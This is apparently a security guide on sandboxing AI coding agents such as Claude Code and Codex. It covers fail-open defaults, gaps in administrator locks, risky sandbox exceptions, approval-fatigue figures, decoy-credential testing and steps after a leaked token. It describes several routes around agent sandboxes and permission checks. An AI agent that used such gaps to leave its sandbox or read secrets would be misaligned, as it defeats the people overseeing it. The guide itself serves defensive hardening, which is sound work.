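Codex users can test the shell without involving the model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documents `codex sandbox`, which runs any command under Codex's limits and, on macOS, can also log what the sandbox blocked. With Codex's default settings, the decoy credential stays readable until the developer adds a rule blocking access to it.

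The claude-sandbox project automates this kind of test. According to its *Verification checks*, it runs 18 pass-or-fail checks against the live Claude process and returns an error if any fails, so a build server can run it after every change. Repeating the test matters because a pass applies only to the agent version, machine and settings tested.

### Failing open and failing closed

Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. Anthropic says that if a required package is missing or the platform isn't supported, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox instead of refusing to run, which would be failing closed. For example, if a developer copies a working settings file from a Mac to a new Linux laptop without bubblewrap, commands run unsandboxed even though the file turns the sandbox on.

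If the sandbox is unavailable, permission prompts still provide some protection, because Claude Code's automatic approval covers only commands that run inside the sandbox. An unattended run with prompts off has no such fallback. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox breaks after passing the startup check, Claude Code keeps the session open but refuses each sandboxed command.

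OpenAI says that Codex refuses to run a command if the macOS sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, it refuses combinations of read and write rules that its fallback mechanisms can't enforce. The developer loses some time but finds out about the problem at once.

If Codex can't fetch company rules from OpenAI's service and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. A company can guard against this by also putting the rules in a file on each machine, which Codex reads separately.

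| What goes wrong | Default result | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code can't start its sandbox | Commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable` set to true |
| A command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox | Claude may ask to run it outside | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to false |
| A command contacts a host that nobody approved | Claude Code asks, or allows it if prompts are off | `strictAllowlist` set to true |
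| Codex can't enforce a policy | Codex refuses the command | None needed |
| Codex's automatic reviewer breaks down | The action doesn't run | None needed |
| Codex can't fetch company rules | Codex runs without them | The same rules in the system's `requirements.toml` |

Mistakes in a settings file can also switch off a protection. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code rejects a developer's entire settings file if its JSON (the text format it uses) is invalid. Since the sandbox is off by default, a misplaced comma in the file that turns it on would presumably leave it off. Claude Code treats some invalid entries in a company's settings more strictly, for example by blocking a credential outright. But it deliberately ignores an invalid limit on its own version, so that a bad policy update can't stop everyone from working.

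### What administrators can lock

Companies can deploy managed settings, which override a developer's own value for any setting with a single value, such as `enabled`. Lists are merged across settings files, so a developer can add entries unless the company locks the list. Anthropic provides locks for the lists of readable paths and allowed domains, but not for `excludedCommands` or `allowWrite`.

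Even if a company requires the sandbox and forbids retrying commands outside it, a developer can still add `npm *` to the excluded commands. Every installation script that the agent starts through npm would then run with the developer's full access. Exclusions in a stranger's repository don't create this risk, because Claude Code ignores a repository's exclusions once the company has forbidden those retries.

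A company can also switch off its own sandbox policy by accident. By default, Claude Code applies the highest-ranked source of managed settings and ignores nearly everything in the others. If a company keeps its sandbox policy in a file on each laptop and someone later sets an unrelated option in the web console, which ranks higher, Claude Code would use the console settings and the file would no longer turn the sandbox on. Anthropic says the `/status` command shows the source in use and, in recent versions, the sources skipped, while `claude doctor` lists invalid entries.

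Codex has requirements, which developers can't override, and managed defaults, which they can change until Codex next starts. According to OpenAI, requirements can rule out full-access mode and block reads of chosen paths. Developers can still add allowed domains unless the administrator makes the company's list exclusive. On native Windows, the block on reads applies to Codex's file tools but not to shell commands, a gap the decoy test would expose.

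Anthropic notes that a developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the policy, and that the policy doesn't affect other tools. If the company's rules make ordinary work impossible, a developer can switch to an agent the company doesn't manage.

### Exceptions that accumulate

Anthropic rates the effort of setting up its command sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. However, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

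For example, the policy that makandra published as a reasonable default forbids Claude to retry failed commands outside the sandbox, but its exceptions together leave several ways around it. Besides the exceptions for Git and Unix sockets, the policy runs GitLab's command-line tool outside the sandbox and allows connections to `storage.googleapis.com`. Each exception probably solved a real problem.

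Browser tests can lead to a worse exception, because Chromium has its own sandbox that needs to create user namespaces. Claude Code on Linux has a setting that permits this. With that setting on, the settings file would still show Claude Code's sandbox as enabled, but Anthropic says developers shouldn't rely on any of its restrictions to stop a malicious command.

The developer should write down why each exception exists and delete any that nobody can explain. They should also run the decoy test through every excluded tool that can start other programs, since those exceptions are the easiest to underestimate.

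### Approval fatigue and the 84% figure

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is higher than Anthropic's earlier figure. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as requests pile up.

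A test by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making the classifier the default, and testers may be less careful than developers whose own files are at stake. The classifier may be a better reviewer than a tired person, but it doesn't replace a sandbox because it missed 116 commands.

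When Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The announcement doesn't say how many people or sessions this covered, and Anthropic's staff may work differently from other developers. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how many secrets stayed readable or whether people judged the remaining prompts better.

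An 84% cut in prompts would leave eight for a developer who used to see 50 in a session. If Anthropic's later test is a guide, that developer would be more alert than someone on their fiftieth prompt but would still miss about five of every six dangerous commands. Some of the remaining prompts would also be requests to leave the sandbox, which are the riskiest to approve.

The reduction in prompts also depends on a setting that approves sandboxed commands automatically. Anthropic turned that setting off by default in version 2.1.324, so a developer who only sets `enabled` in a settings file now still gets the ordinary prompts.

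### How many developers use a sandbox

Nobody seems to have published an independent count of developers who turn on a sandbox. The nearest evidence is in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), which examined 10,008 public repositories containing configuration files for AI agents and found only 31 genuine declarations of what an agent may do, about 0.3%. The paper calls this result indicative, because the formats vary and a few search errors would change the figure.

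That number is weak evidence about sandbox use. Codex's sandbox needs no configuration file, and Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel saves the developer's choice in a local file that it configures Git to ignore, so a survey of repositories would miss both.

Developers do write security rules for agents in plain language, although the model may not follow them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security-related content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.3% because the samples differ too much.

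### Updates, disposable environments and logs

Updates fix faults that no setting can. Before version 2.1.224, for example, Claude could read files under a blocked directory if the developer had typed the path with a slash at the end, as in `~/.aws/`. Updates can also change defaults, as the update to automatic approval did, so the developer should repeat the decoy test after each one. Anthropic lets companies set a minimum version, but this only stops older versions from starting, so a session left open for weeks keeps running the old version.

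Disposable containers and virtual machines need upkeep too. The developer should rebuild their images regularly, because an old image still has the old flaws in its tools. Useful logs have to be copied out before the environment is deleted, preferably to a place where the agent can't write.

Those logs should record which commands ran, which hosts they contacted and what the sandbox refused, but not command output or login headers. OpenAI recommends keeping the text of prompts out of Codex's monitoring data unless company policy explicitly allows storing it. It also recommends periodically comparing developers' settings with the company's. After running the checks in an ordinary terminal and through every route, the developer can search the logs and saved sessions for the decoy credential. Any log that contains it would probably have recorded a real one.

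### After a suspected exposure

Suppose the developer finds the GitHub token in a saved session, next to a request to a host they don't recognize. They should act before working out exactly what happened, in this order:

1. Stop the session, so that the agent can't pick up the new credential, but keep the transcript, the logs and the environment as evidence.
2. Revoke the token at GitHub before investigating, since a thief may use it within seconds.
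3. Close the route by which the agent read the token, then create a replacement with fewer permissions and a shorter life.
4. Review how the old token was used, from the time the agent could first read it until the developer revoked it. Revocation doesn't undo what a thief has already done, so the developer should look for new keys, new accounts, changed workflows and published packages.

If the live website depends on the secret, revoking it causes an outage. The developer can create the replacement first if that takes only a few minutes, but shouldn't leave the old secret valid overnight. The developer should also replace and revoke the other secrets that the session could read, even if they don't appear in the transcript, because a script can read a file without printing it.

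### Judging whether a setup is adequate

A reviewer can judge a setup only against a stated risk.

- For the agent's mistakes on a familiar project, the decoy write should fail from the shell and from build scripts. The agent should have no credential that can change live data, and there should be a backup it can't delete.
- For instructions hidden in what the agent reads, the decoy credential and the unapproved site should also be out of reach through every route, including MCP servers. The developer should know what each approved host would accept as an upload, and should run the changed project's tests inside the sandbox.
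- For hostile code, the agent should work in a virtual machine that holds no valuable credentials, and the developer should delete it afterward.
- For unattended runs, one boundary should enclose the whole agent, and the settings for startup, retries and unapproved hosts should all fail closed.
- For any of these, someone should have run the decoy test on the current version, be able to explain every exception, and know how to revoke each secret the agent can use.
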